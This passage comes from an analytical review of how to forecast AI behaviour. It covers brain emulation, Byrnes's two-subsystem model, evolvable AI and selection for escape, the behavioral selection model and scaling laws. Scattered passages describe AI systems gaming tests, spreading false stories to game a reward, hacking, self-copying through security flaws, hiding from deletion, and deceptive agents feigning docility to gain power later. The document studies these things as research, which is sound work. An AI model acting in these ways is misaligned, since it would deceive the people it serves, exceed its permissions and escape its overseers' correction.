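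The curve is a sketch of the argument, with no data behind it. A toy formula shows how much depends on the steepness of the second line. Let *s* be the similarity, from 0 to 1. Subtract *s*/2 for messiness and add *s*²⁰ for inherited values, as in the example of the 20 mechanisms:

safety = *s*²⁰ − *s*/2

A machine with no resemblance to a brain scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 0.5. The score is lowest at a similarity of about 0.82, and a copy needs a similarity above 0.96 to beat a machine with no resemblance. If human values depend on only three mechanisms, so that the formula has *s*³ instead, that threshold falls to 0.71. These numbers are invented, but they show that a copy most people would call very good could have close to the worst possible score.

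Eth's curve plots safety, not predictability. A faithful emulation of a notorious tyrant would be fairly predictable but very unsafe. An emulation of a kind stranger would be safer but harder to predict. The safety of a near-complete copy therefore depends on how good the original person was, and its predictability depends on how well people knew them. A graph of predictability might still dip in the middle. Forecasters can use the designers' understanding, if any, to predict a system built from scratch, and knowledge of the original person to predict an emulation, but they may have neither for brain-like AI.

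### The case for building emulations first

Eth argues that it would be better to develop emulations before AI built from scratch. Explaining fairness or happiness to a machine is extremely hard, whereas an emulation would already have a human grasp of both. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies. The brain tolerates small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm, and there is no reason to expect the same tolerance from an AI built from scratch. Even a bad emulation might not be a catastrophe at first, since seven billion minds of human ability already existed and none had taken over the world.

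Eth also expects people to prefer copying those more ethical than themselves, especially while the technology is new and the public is debating whom to copy. These emulations could then work quickly on making other kinds of AI safe. In Bostrom's example, emulations run 100,000 times faster than a biological brain, so a six-month lead over competitors would give them 50,000 years to work on the problem.

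Screening is the part of this case that matters most for prediction. It could plausibly work for an emulation living something like an ordinary human life, but psychologists developed their methods on people with bodies, whom nobody could copy, speed up or edit. Bostrom similarly argues that people's extensive experience of what human minds can and cannot do doesn't tell them how a digitised mind would respond to changes meant to make it cleverer. He thinks an AI designed by careful engineers might be more predictable under such changes than an emulation.

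### Bad copies, selected copies and a second transition

In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom predicts that a cruder kind of emulation would come before a faithful copy and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to his chapter, notes that a copy might need to be more accurate to capture human values than to do economically useful work. A company that only wanted the work done could therefore stop improving the copy before it had captured those values. The copy would seem skilled and recognisably human, and people might not notice which motives it lacked until a situation arose in which they mattered.

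Even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave unexpectedly. Bostrom points out that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that it is hard to predict how someone would act with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world. Forecasters know a lot about how people behave in offices and families, but no human has ever been in that situation.

Competition could also change which people get copied. Eth discusses *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world where renting an emulation usually costs less than hiring a person. Employers would make the most copies of the most profitable workers and keep any training or mental adjustments that raised profits further. Eth accepts that this pressure could overwhelm any preference for copying ethical people. Hanson expects the typical emulation to be smarter, more patient and more devoted to work than most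 people today and, on weaker evidence, more law-abiding and trustworthy. If so, selection wouldn't make emulations unpredictable, but forecasters would need to know which traits employers pay for as well as what people are generally like.

Research aimed at emulation, at the top of Eth's curve, might instead produce brain-like AI, at the bottom. Bostrom calls this a technology coupling. The scans and models needed for emulation would also help people build brain-like AI, which is easier because it doesn't have to reproduce a particular person. Research on brains and behaviour has contributed to AI before. Early artificial neurons came out of work on neuroanatomy, and behaviourist psychology inspired reinforcement learning.

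Eth proposes speeding up work on nanoscale probes, which would record activity inside living brain cells. He argues that emulation probably needs them because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at the junctions between them, whereas brain-like AI might need only general principles of how the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed doing without probes by combining automated scans of preserved brains with laboratory experiments on neurons. If they are right, better probes would favour emulation less than Eth hopes.

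Finally, emulation would probably not be the last kind of AI. Both writers expect AI without the brain's constraints to become more powerful in the end, so a world that built emulations first would go through two risky transitions. If *r*₁ is the risk of catastrophe in the first and *r*₂ the risk in the second for a world that survives the first, then

total risk = *r*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*r*₂

Suppose going straight to synthetic AI carries a 20% risk and the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk. Building emulations first is then safer only if it cuts the risk of the later transition to synthetic AI to below about 16%. Bostrom thinks emulations would cut that risk but finds it very unclear whether they would cut it enough. Eth thinks they would. Neither estimates *r*₁ or *r*₂, so their disagreement is a matter of judgement. Either way, a thorough understanding of emulations would help forecasters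 only until the second transition, when they would have to predict the behaviour of machines that were not copied from a human brain.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Bostrom and Eth hold that brain-like AI would lack human motives by default, but they do not explain where in the brain those motives come from. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, tries to explain this in a series of essays revised in 2026. In *Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem.

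The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. It begins life with more or less random settings and a set of learning rules, and from experience it builds a model of the world and learns to plan. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn in this way. The genome specifies its circuits, which run reflexes and send signals that reward or discourage what the learning subsystem does. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a human and a squirrel have broadly similar learning subsystems, but the human's brainstem rewards gaining social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

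The steering subsystem needs its own crude senses because the genome cannot encode in advance which cells in the cortex will come to represent, say, a hawk. Mice seem to have a separate circuit in the brainstem that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes them run. Social motives are harder to explain this way. No gene could specify the idea of a respected colleague, yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one.

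Byrnes's proposed solution, described in an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, is that the brain has hundreds or even thousands of circuits that take input from the learning subsystem and learn to predict particular innate reactions. For example, babies laugh when they detect slight signs of danger but are basically safe, as when someone tickles them. A circuit that learns to predict this laughter could gradually connect it with more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, until the grown child laughs at a joke. Learned ideas could come to trigger innate shame or sympathy in the same way.

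The essay in Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details but cites some supporting evidence. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put detailed, species-specific instructions in those regions and left the cortex as a general learner. This evidence is fairly indirect, because a region could need many cell types for other reasons.

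Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three categories. The first contains innate drives that may be necessary for general intelligence, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to human speech. The second contains drives that are part of human nature but not necessary for intelligence, such as hunger, disgust and the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. The third contains anything else a programmer might write, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

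Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence doesn't require social instincts is that some highly intelligent people lack the usual ones. High-functioning sociopaths can plan, do science and correctly answer questions about ethics without being moved by ethics. Byrnes relies partly on having known a couple of them well, which is thin evidence. He also mentions a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions but still has general intelligence. Her case is a problem for Eth's point about small errors, since it suggests that brain damage can remove some social feelings without removing general intelligence.

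### The same learner with two different rewards

Byrnes lists a drive to predict stock prices among the things a programmer might add. Two copies of one brain-like learner could have the same learning rules and curiosity, read the same news and talk to the same traders. Both could discover that one trader is frightened by a rumour that a company is about to fail.

The programmers have given the first copy a human social drive, so it finds other people's distress unpleasant in itself and their gratitude pleasant. It might check the rumour for the trader or try to calm him down. It might also pass the rumour on to impress somebody else, because human social drives include a desire for status.

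The second copy gets a reward for predicting the company's share price. For a forecast *p* and an actual price *x*, the reward is −(*p* − *x*)². The trader's fear now matters to it only as a sign that he will sell. Suppose it has forecast a price of 100 and the price is heading for 96, for a reward of −16. It could study harder and forecast better next time. If it is capable enough, it could also spread a false story that lifts the price to 100, for a reward of 0. It understands the trader as well as the first copy does, and it also knows that people disapprove of lying to investors.

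Byrnes expects rewards of this kind to work well at first. An AI with a drive to increase a bank balance would earn money until it became competent enough to borrow it or hack into the bank's website. He also expects developers to use such rewards, because they are easy to write and get results, whereas nobody knows how to write code for human sympathy. He therefore thinks brain-like AI will have "radically nonhuman" motives by default. His conclusion is partly a forecast about developers, and it could be wrong if neuroscientists worked out the social drives in time and developers chose to include them.

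If Byrnes is right, knowing that an AI is "brain-like" helps a forecaster predict what it could learn to do but is little help in predicting what it would want. For that, the forecaster needs to know the reward, and even the reward isn't enough. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which come from a complicated interaction between drives and learned ideas. The second copy might come to value accurate forecasts, a rising reward signal or control over the market, and any of these values could have earned it the same rewards so far.

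### Values from rewards or from upbringing

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI safety, has a similar picture of the cortex but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He describes the brain as a universal learning machine. The genome supplies learning rules, a rough layout, a reward system and a few simple circuits, and experience supplies nearly everything else. He attributes 99.999% of the adult mind to culture. On this view, a general learner that grew up in the real world in something like a human body would develop something like a human mind. Forecasters should therefore look mainly at what an AI learned from, and developers could shape its values by educating it in carefully designed virtual worlds.

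Cannell's best evidence comes from brain regions that have taken on new functions. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, which then developed many features of visual cortex. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision. One critic objected that brain functions usually appear in the same places in different people, that damage to a region can leave lasting deficits, and that the rerouted cortex works less well than normal visual cortex. Cannell replied that the regular layout could reflect which regions lie closest to which inputs.

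These experiments support the view, shared by Cannell and Byrnes, that the cortex is a general learner. They are less relevant to where values come from, since a ferret that sees with a different part of its cortex may still want everything it wanted before. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker reject the general-learner view because they think evolution built many specialised abilities into the brain. If they are right, copying only the cortex's learning rules might reproduce neither human abilities nor human motives.

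History offers better evidence that upbringing shapes values. Bostrom, who argues against permanently fixing today's morality in a machine, notes that people in sixteenth-century Paris burned cats for entertainment and that slavery was widespread in the American South only about 150 years before he wrote. Human biology can hardly have changed much since then, so people with much the same innate drives can acquire very different values. But all these people had human drives. Supporting Cannell's conclusion about AI would require a learner that lacked those drives, grew up among humans and still came to care about people. Sociopaths are the nearest natural example, and they suggest that such a learner would not come to care, although they differ from other people in more than one way.

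Byrnes also doubts that the effects of an upbringing would last. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he argues that programmers would control only the childhood of an AI that keeps learning throughout its life, and that over time the AI would settle into whatever behaviour worked best in the real world given its reward. He compares the programmers to parents whose children behave well at home, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. Developers could test this disagreement by giving identical learners the same education but different rewards, then comparing their behaviour after a long period of further learning.

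### Are language models enough?

Byrnes's account of the brain has little to offer AI safety if language models can reach AGI without the features he describes, as the essay in Asterisk acknowledges. He thinks they can't, and he considers today's models a poor guide to how brain-like AI would behave. According to his 2026 revision, language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, which has the side benefit of making them more or less follow instructions in a common-sense way. A brain-like AI would get its abilities by pursuing rewards, so he expects it to look for loopholes.

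Today's frontier systems also get some of their ability from reinforcement learning, as Lorica's comparison of two OpenAI models suggested, so the contrast is less sharp for them. By Byrnes's reasoning, imitation should become less reassuring as reinforcement learning contributes more, and forecasters should already be asking what these systems are rewarded for.

Byrnes's claim about the limits of language models depends on continual learning, the capacity to keep building on what one has learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that in humans the hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones, while the cortex changes more slowly, and that language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus. In comments on his essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a language model that is trained on text with all linear algebra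 removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read while it works. He predicts that it could not solve hard problems that the textbooks don't answer.

Byrnes's reason is that the model's parameters stay fixed while it reads. For each token it produces, it has a fixed number of processing layers to make sense of the books. But a reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, and he thinks there are too many such steps to fit in those layers. A human student would change as she read, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week would make sense in the fourth.

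One commenter replied that a model can write notes, which carry the results of its last layers back to its first ones, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations it can use quickly. Byrnes answered that such notes would only add to the textbook, and the model would again have to understand them from scratch. Another commenter pointed to a method from the company Sakana that turns documents directly into changes to a model's parameters, but Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he proposed it, so his prediction remained a conjecture.

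In support, Byrnes cited reports that language models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is innovative enough. Such reports go out of date as models improve, so they are weak evidence of a permanent limit. But major discoveries by a model would not refute his narrower prediction, because the model could make them using concepts learned in training, without mastering a whole unfamiliar field from its notes.

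His other main example is starting a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. In his 2026 revision he judged that language models fell far short of this. But a system could fail that test and still change the world a great deal. The commenter who suggested notes also argued that AI might not need such deep continual learning to automate AI research, because training already gives it well-developed concepts from statistics, machine learning and related fields. If so, language models could take over designing new AI systems even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra.

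## Arguments about AI produced by evolution

An evolved AI could acquire drives that nobody wrote, whereas in Byrnes's account a brain-like AI would get its drives from whoever wrote its reward function. If AI systems multiply and the copies differ, traits that help a system multiply will become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them. Some writers conclude that evolution would make AI systems as selfish as it made most animals. Others reply that people decide which AI systems to copy, so AI is more likely to turn out like a domesticated animal than a wild one.

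Unlike Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, this one applies even to systems that don't reason about their goals or have none, such as a virus, which spreads without wanting to.

### What selection predicts

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions don't require DNA or living cells, so software can meet them too. Where they hold, a forecaster can predict that traits which help a system multiply will spread, even without knowing anything about its inner workings.

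The mechanism is harder to predict. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, report that most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals resisted penicillin six years after the drug's introduction. Anyone who understood selection could have expected some kind of resistance. They also describe a bacterium of farmed salmon and trout that evaded a vaccine in four separate lineages, each with a different mutation affecting the same pathway. A biologist might have predicted that the bacterium would evade the vaccine, and conceivably which pathway would be affected, but could hardly have predicted the specific mutations.

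Software can spread in even more ways. A program can multiply because people find it useful, because it is hard to delete, or because it breaks into other people's computers. A popular calculator app and a computer worm are both very fit in the biological sense. Forecasters can therefore predict little from the fact that traits which aid copying will spread unless they also know which traits aid copying, and this depends on who or what does the selecting.

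### Breeders and ecosystems

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS in April 2026. In it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such evolution requires copying, variation that later copies inherit, and differences in how well the variants spread. Copying can include reusing a model, fine-tuning it or combining it with another, according to The Brighter Side of News' account of the paper, *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

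Müller and colleagues describe a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness function and control reproduction. The evolved teams of agents in *EvoMAS* are an example. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a fitness function. Variants compete for scarce resources such as memory or processor time, and those that get more leave more copies. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in such settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems, citing digital worlds in which parasitic programs evolved.

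With a breeder, a forecaster would look first at the breeder's score and the ways a candidate could earn it. In an ecosystem, the forecaster has to look for anything in the environment that a system could exploit to multiply, and nobody has a list of those things.

AI could also vary in ways that animals can't. Developers can let later models inherit what earlier ones learned, merge two models, or move a useful component from one to another. A language model can borrow from public code, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species, and reason about which change would help. Müller and colleagues expect these abilities to make AI evolve much faster than living things. Some changes should be easier to predict, because those a language model proposes are less random than mutations, and someone familiar with the model might guess them. But the changes can also be much larger, and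 a forecaster who extrapolates from small past changes would then be badly wrong.

Evolved AI could be dangerous without being AGI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper, notes that the rabies virus manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving physical robots could do significant harm with only the intelligence of animals. Dangerous behaviour could therefore appear in systems that forecasters had ignored because they seemed too stupid.

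Researchers disagree about how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. The April paper acknowledged that self-improving agents mostly ran in closed test environments and that no known agent could fully replicate itself. The same team's *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) was less reassuring. It cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. It granted that this ability had not evolved, but argued that the ability would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

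### Does imperfect control breed escape?

Müller and colleagues predict that, whatever the system is like, any imperfect attempt to control its reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help it escape the control. They compare this with antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

The arithmetic can be dramatic. Suppose that a program has spread without permission and a security team tries to delete it. Each round of deletion leaves 1% of the ordinary copies but 10% of the copies of a rare variant that hides better. The survivors then multiply until the next round. The variant's odds, meaning the number of variant copies for each ordinary one, rise tenfold every time:

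odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × (0.10 / 0.01)ⁿ

If the variant starts at one in a million, it is as common as the ordinary program after six rounds and a hundred times as common after eight. This calculation doesn't depend on how the variant hides.

The calculation assumes that copies inherit the ability to hide, that both kinds multiply equally fast between rounds, and that the team never changes its methods. If the team learned after three rounds to find the variant as easily as the ordinary program, the odds would stay at one in a thousand.

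The odds also don't show how many copies remain. Suppose there are 100 million ordinary copies and 100 of the variant, and each survivor becomes 50 copies before the next round. The ordinary program halves each round while the variant grows fivefold, so after six rounds there are about 1.6 million of each. If each survivor becomes only 5 copies, the variant halves each round. Its odds rise just as fast, but after six rounds the expected number of copies of each kind is only one or two. Control that is far from perfect can still wipe out a program if it deletes even the best-hidden copies faster than they multiply.

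Some imperfect controls in biology have lasted. Kennedy and Read note that resistance to vaccines has rarely evolved, though vaccines put pathogens under heavy pressure, as drugs do. Smallpox died out because no strain emerged that could pass between vaccinated people. One reason Kennedy and Read give is that vaccines usually act before an infection has grown, so the pathogen population is small and has few variants. Likewise, if only one copy of the hiding program existed when the deletions began, the first round would have a 90% chance of removing it. The other reason is that vaccines prompt the body to attack a pathogen at many points at once. If one copy in a thousand can evade each of three controls, and the three abilities are independent, only one in a billion can evade them all.

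These protections can fail. A vaccine against Marek's disease kept chickens from falling ill but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved to overcome two generations of vaccine. In the salmon bacterium, a single mutation defeated several lines of attack. An AI agent might do something similar on purpose. If it could read about the controls and rewrite its own code, it could change several traits together, and the one-in-a-billion figure would be far too low. Bacteria cannot study a drug in this way, so directed variation is a stronger part of Müller and colleagues' case than the comparison with antibiotics.

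The proposed remedy is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under central human control that is "absolute and complete". The record of vaccines suggests that early control with several independent barriers could work without being perfect. It gives much less reason to expect control to work on a program that has already spread widely.

### Domesticated or feral

Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in PNAS in July 2026. In a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he accepts that blind evolution would be dangerous but denies that AI is undergoing it. He and Friederich had already argued that AI is domesticated, judging domestication by who controls reproduction. Farmers decide which cows breed, whereas most house cats choose their own mates, which is why biologists often regard cats as incompletely domesticated. By this test AI is more like a cow, because GPT-4 did not produce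 GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving varied copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich wrote mainly in answer to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition between companies already meets Lewontin's conditions and will therefore favour selfish AI. They agree that it meets the conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. Dogs that bite people tend to leave fewer puppies. Whether selection favours selfishness depends on what the selectors reward, so Lewontin's conditions alone are not enough to predict it.

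By the same reasoning, domesticated AI need not be safe, as Boudry and Friederich say. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Evolutionary search can also make language-model agents either safer or less safe. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) raised safety scores by 79.4% on average when they selected for safety as well as capability, but produced vulnerable systems when they selected for weakness against attack. On this view, predicting how evolved AI will behave largely means predicting what its breeders will want.

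It is not always clear who the breeder is. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which are bug fixes and coding problems, and that the results largely determine which agents are picked for rewriting. He seems to be right about this system. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to need special controls, and that they should assess both the model and everything around it.

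Anyone can copy and modify openly available models, and Müller and colleagues argue that selection by so many people looks more like an ecology than animal husbandry. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also produced the medieval varieties of crops, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. On this view, a criminal who breeds harmful AI is still a breeder and is responsible for the result, much as a tobacco company is responsible for how addictive its cigarettes are.

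But people can select for a trait without noticing it, which Darwin called unconscious selection. A company might keep whichever version of a chatbot brings users back most often, without knowing that they return because it makes them anxious when they leave. People would have controlled every act of copying without choosing the anxiety. Whether this counts as domestication depends partly on the definition, which biologists have not settled for animals either. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accept that one proposed definition removes the line between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people. For forecasting, it matters more whether the selectors can see the trait they are selecting.

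### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Müller and colleagues raise the more basic objection that AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that keeps people in control of other species. Breeders selected cows for milk and maize for cob size, neither of which helps a cow or a maize plant escape. Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess computers for skill have not made them harder to control.

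Chess is a poor test because playing better chess doesn't help a program avoid deletion. A general-purpose agent that finds security flaws for its owner could use the same skill to copy itself elsewhere. Boudry's reply still has some merit, since the ability to escape is different from a tendency to try. He expects such a tendency only if people program it or if it arises over thousands of generations of blind selection. But once copies are spreading without supervision, even an accidental tendency to make more copies would become more common.

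The opponents also disagree about testing. Müller and colleagues argue in their July reply that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, so rare and catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 tasks. A breeder who tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but a million tasks in real use would produce about 100. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing the underlying genetics. This is true but not very reassuring, since Boudry and Friederich mention that potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A failure in a widely used AI model could also harm more people than a bad potato, because it could occur in millions of places at once.

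Deception would make outward behaviour an even worse guide. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system that understood how people select it could pretend to be docile, but they object that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For evolution to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without prompting developers to select against the trait. Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, so deception lowers a model's fitness.

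Yet a company that catches only some deceptive models is like the security team that deletes only some copies. It reduces deception overall, but a larger share of what remains is hard to detect. The size of this effect depends on the number of rounds of selection. A developer that releases a few major models a year goes through few rounds, as Boudry and Friederich's objection suggests, but selection also happens during training, where there are vastly more.

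Market pressure is less decisive than either side's analogies suggest. Hendrycks expects competition to reward risky AI. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its workings are opaque. A plane crash is also public and usually has an identifiable cause. If an AI system gives subtly bad advice, customers may not notice, and so may not switch to a better one.

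### If AI did go feral

Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually escape and reproduce without supervision, by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey.

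Those examples may be the wrong ones, because a parasite needs its host, while a feral AI might need only electricity and computers, which would make it a competitor. Competitors sometimes destroy one another. Boudry himself mentions the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction. Müller and colleagues cite the cyanobacteria, microbes whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the Earth uninhabitable for earlier life. Boudry replies that domesticated AI would help hunt down feral AI. That could work if the domesticated systems were at least as capable as the feral ones and reliably on the human side.

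A commenter on his essay pointed out that escaped dogs are more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred. An escaped AI would likewise start with the traits its developers gave it. A forecaster could therefore rely on knowledge of its training at first, but would have to give more weight to the new environment as the generations passed. That initial period might be short for software.

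The two sides are fairly close on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and accepts that it would be very hard to predict which kinds of feral AI would cause trouble.

### When the search rewards novelty

In the arguments so far, the selection pressure is stable, whether it comes from a breeder's test or a shortage of memory. An open-ended search has no fixed target and keeps candidates because they do something new. A common way to measure novelty is to compare each candidate's behaviour with an archive of earlier behaviours.

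A search could breed robots to move through a maze of 100 rooms. If it scores robots by how close they finish to the exit, a forecaster can predict that later robots will tend to finish closer, unless the search gets stuck in a dead end. If it instead scores them by how far they finish from every room where an earlier robot finished, each success lowers the score for repeating the same behaviour. The best behaviour then depends on where earlier robots finished, which nobody knows until the search has run. Some people would say that such a search is unpredictable by design, because any behaviour similar enough to earlier ones to be easy to foresee would score badly.

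This is slightly overstated, because a behaviour can be new to the archive without being surprising. A search that had reached rooms 1 to 60 in order would probably reach room 61 next. Even if the 40 remaining rooms were equally likely to be next, an uncertainty of 5.3 bits, a forecaster could be confident that a long enough search would reach them all. As with the chess program, the eventual result can be easier to predict than the individual steps.

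That confidence depends on having a complete list of rooms. Nobody has one for computer programs or for the things an AI agent could do on the internet, so a forecaster can predict that the search will find something new but not what it will be. The programmer still has some influence through choosing what counts as a difference. For example, a search that compares robots by where they finish does not count a new way of walking as a difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines exploration with fixed coding tests, so a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that its agents would get better at those tests, but not what the improved agents would look like.

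### Is a fixed reward easier to predict?

If the reward is fixed, a forecaster at least knows what will score well, but not how a system will earn that score. *The artificial life lesson* describes how an evolutionary search for repairing software passed a test for sorted output by returning an empty list. Systems with different motives can also earn the same reward, as with the agent that learned to collect keys as well as open chests.

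*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a case of this kind, in which developers train a coding agent with reinforcement learning. The reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from a second model. Three possible agents could write the same code in training for different reasons. One seeks only reward. Another has a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and scores well so that its developers will deploy it unchanged. A third has a set of habits, such as passing tests and writing in a style that gets good ratings.

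The three agents may behave very differently after deployment. The first would probably keep acting much as it did in training, while the second would look for chances to gain lasting power. The third might carry on harmlessly or do something strange, depending on its habits. An agent that wanted only to write correct code could score lower than these three, because it would lose points on a faulty test that an agent willing to write incorrect code would pass.

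If all three earn the same reward, selection cannot favour any of them. The ratio in the formula for the hiding program would be 1, so the odds would not change after any number of rounds. A forecaster who thought the paperclip agent was one-tenth as likely as the bundle of habits before training should think the same afterwards.

Developers can try to tell the agents apart, for example by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. The agent that wants reward would accept, whereas the paperclip agent would refuse if it realised that accepting could prevent its deployment. Discarding the models that accept would therefore remove the first kind and leave the second, which is probably more dangerous. The test is still worth running, but if a model understands the test, passing it isn't good evidence that the model's motives are harmless.

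Much then depends on which motives were likely before selection began, and several considerations in the behavioral selection model point in different directions. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours agents like the paperclip maker. Habits are quicker to act on than elaborate plans, which favours the bundle. Today's language models stay fairly close to their pretraining even after reinforcement learning, partly because they never try many of the tricks that would have earned more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an AI might change its own motives by reflecting on them.

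A fixed reward therefore makes behaviour easier to predict in situations like those in training, but helps much less elsewhere. A forecaster also has more information when the search starts with copies of a language model than when it starts with random programs. With random programs, the score is almost the only information available, whereas a language model already has tendencies from human text that the forecaster can examine before the first round of selection.

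## Experiments on emergence: can new abilities be forecast?

Calling an AI system's abilities emergent does not help anyone predict them, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*. In his example, if we replace "emerges" with "comes" in "intelligence emerges from the firing of neurons", we expect exactly the same things as before. As a test, he suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical" and asking whether the sentence became any less informative.

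He is right about this. A forecaster who knows only that next year's model will have emergent abilities has no reason to change their estimate of how likely it is to write good poetry or break into computers. People also tend to call an ability emergent when it surprised them, so the word can simply mean that a forecast failed. But forecasters might still predict an ability that nobody specified and no small model has, if something they can measure in small models changes steadily as models get closer to having it. Researchers have spent several years looking for such measurements.

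### What scaling laws predict

The best forecasts concern a language model's prediction error. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates this error to the model's size, its data and its computing power. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to small models, then put in a large model's size and data to predict its loss. *E* is the loss that no amount of size or data would remove, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and its data grow. If α is 0.3, making a model ten times as large cuts the middle term by about half, so reducing that term from 0.4 to 0.1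 takes a hundred times as many parameters.

Fitting the curve is hard. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, so early language models had too little training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method that matter most in small models, such as how thoroughly the experimenters tuned the training settings.

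Lourie and colleagues tested how much this tuning matters. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on larger ones, up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. In the smallest models, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best possible loss, so someone who tries 4 at random has about a 28% chance of finding a good one. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% came close, which raises that chance to about 73%.

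Even a perfect scaling law would predict only the average loss over all kinds of text. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 10,000, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 10 bits each to zero. Its average loss falls by only 0.001 bits, so a developer could forecast the loss accurately and not notice that the model had learned arithmetic.

### Sudden abilities or harsh marking

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models did no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, until scores rose sharply above a certain size. The tasks included arithmetic, following instructions and reasoning step by step. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

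A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo asked whether the jumps came from the models or from how they were scored. They found that over 92% of the sudden abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which gives no credit unless the answer exactly matches the correct one. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size.

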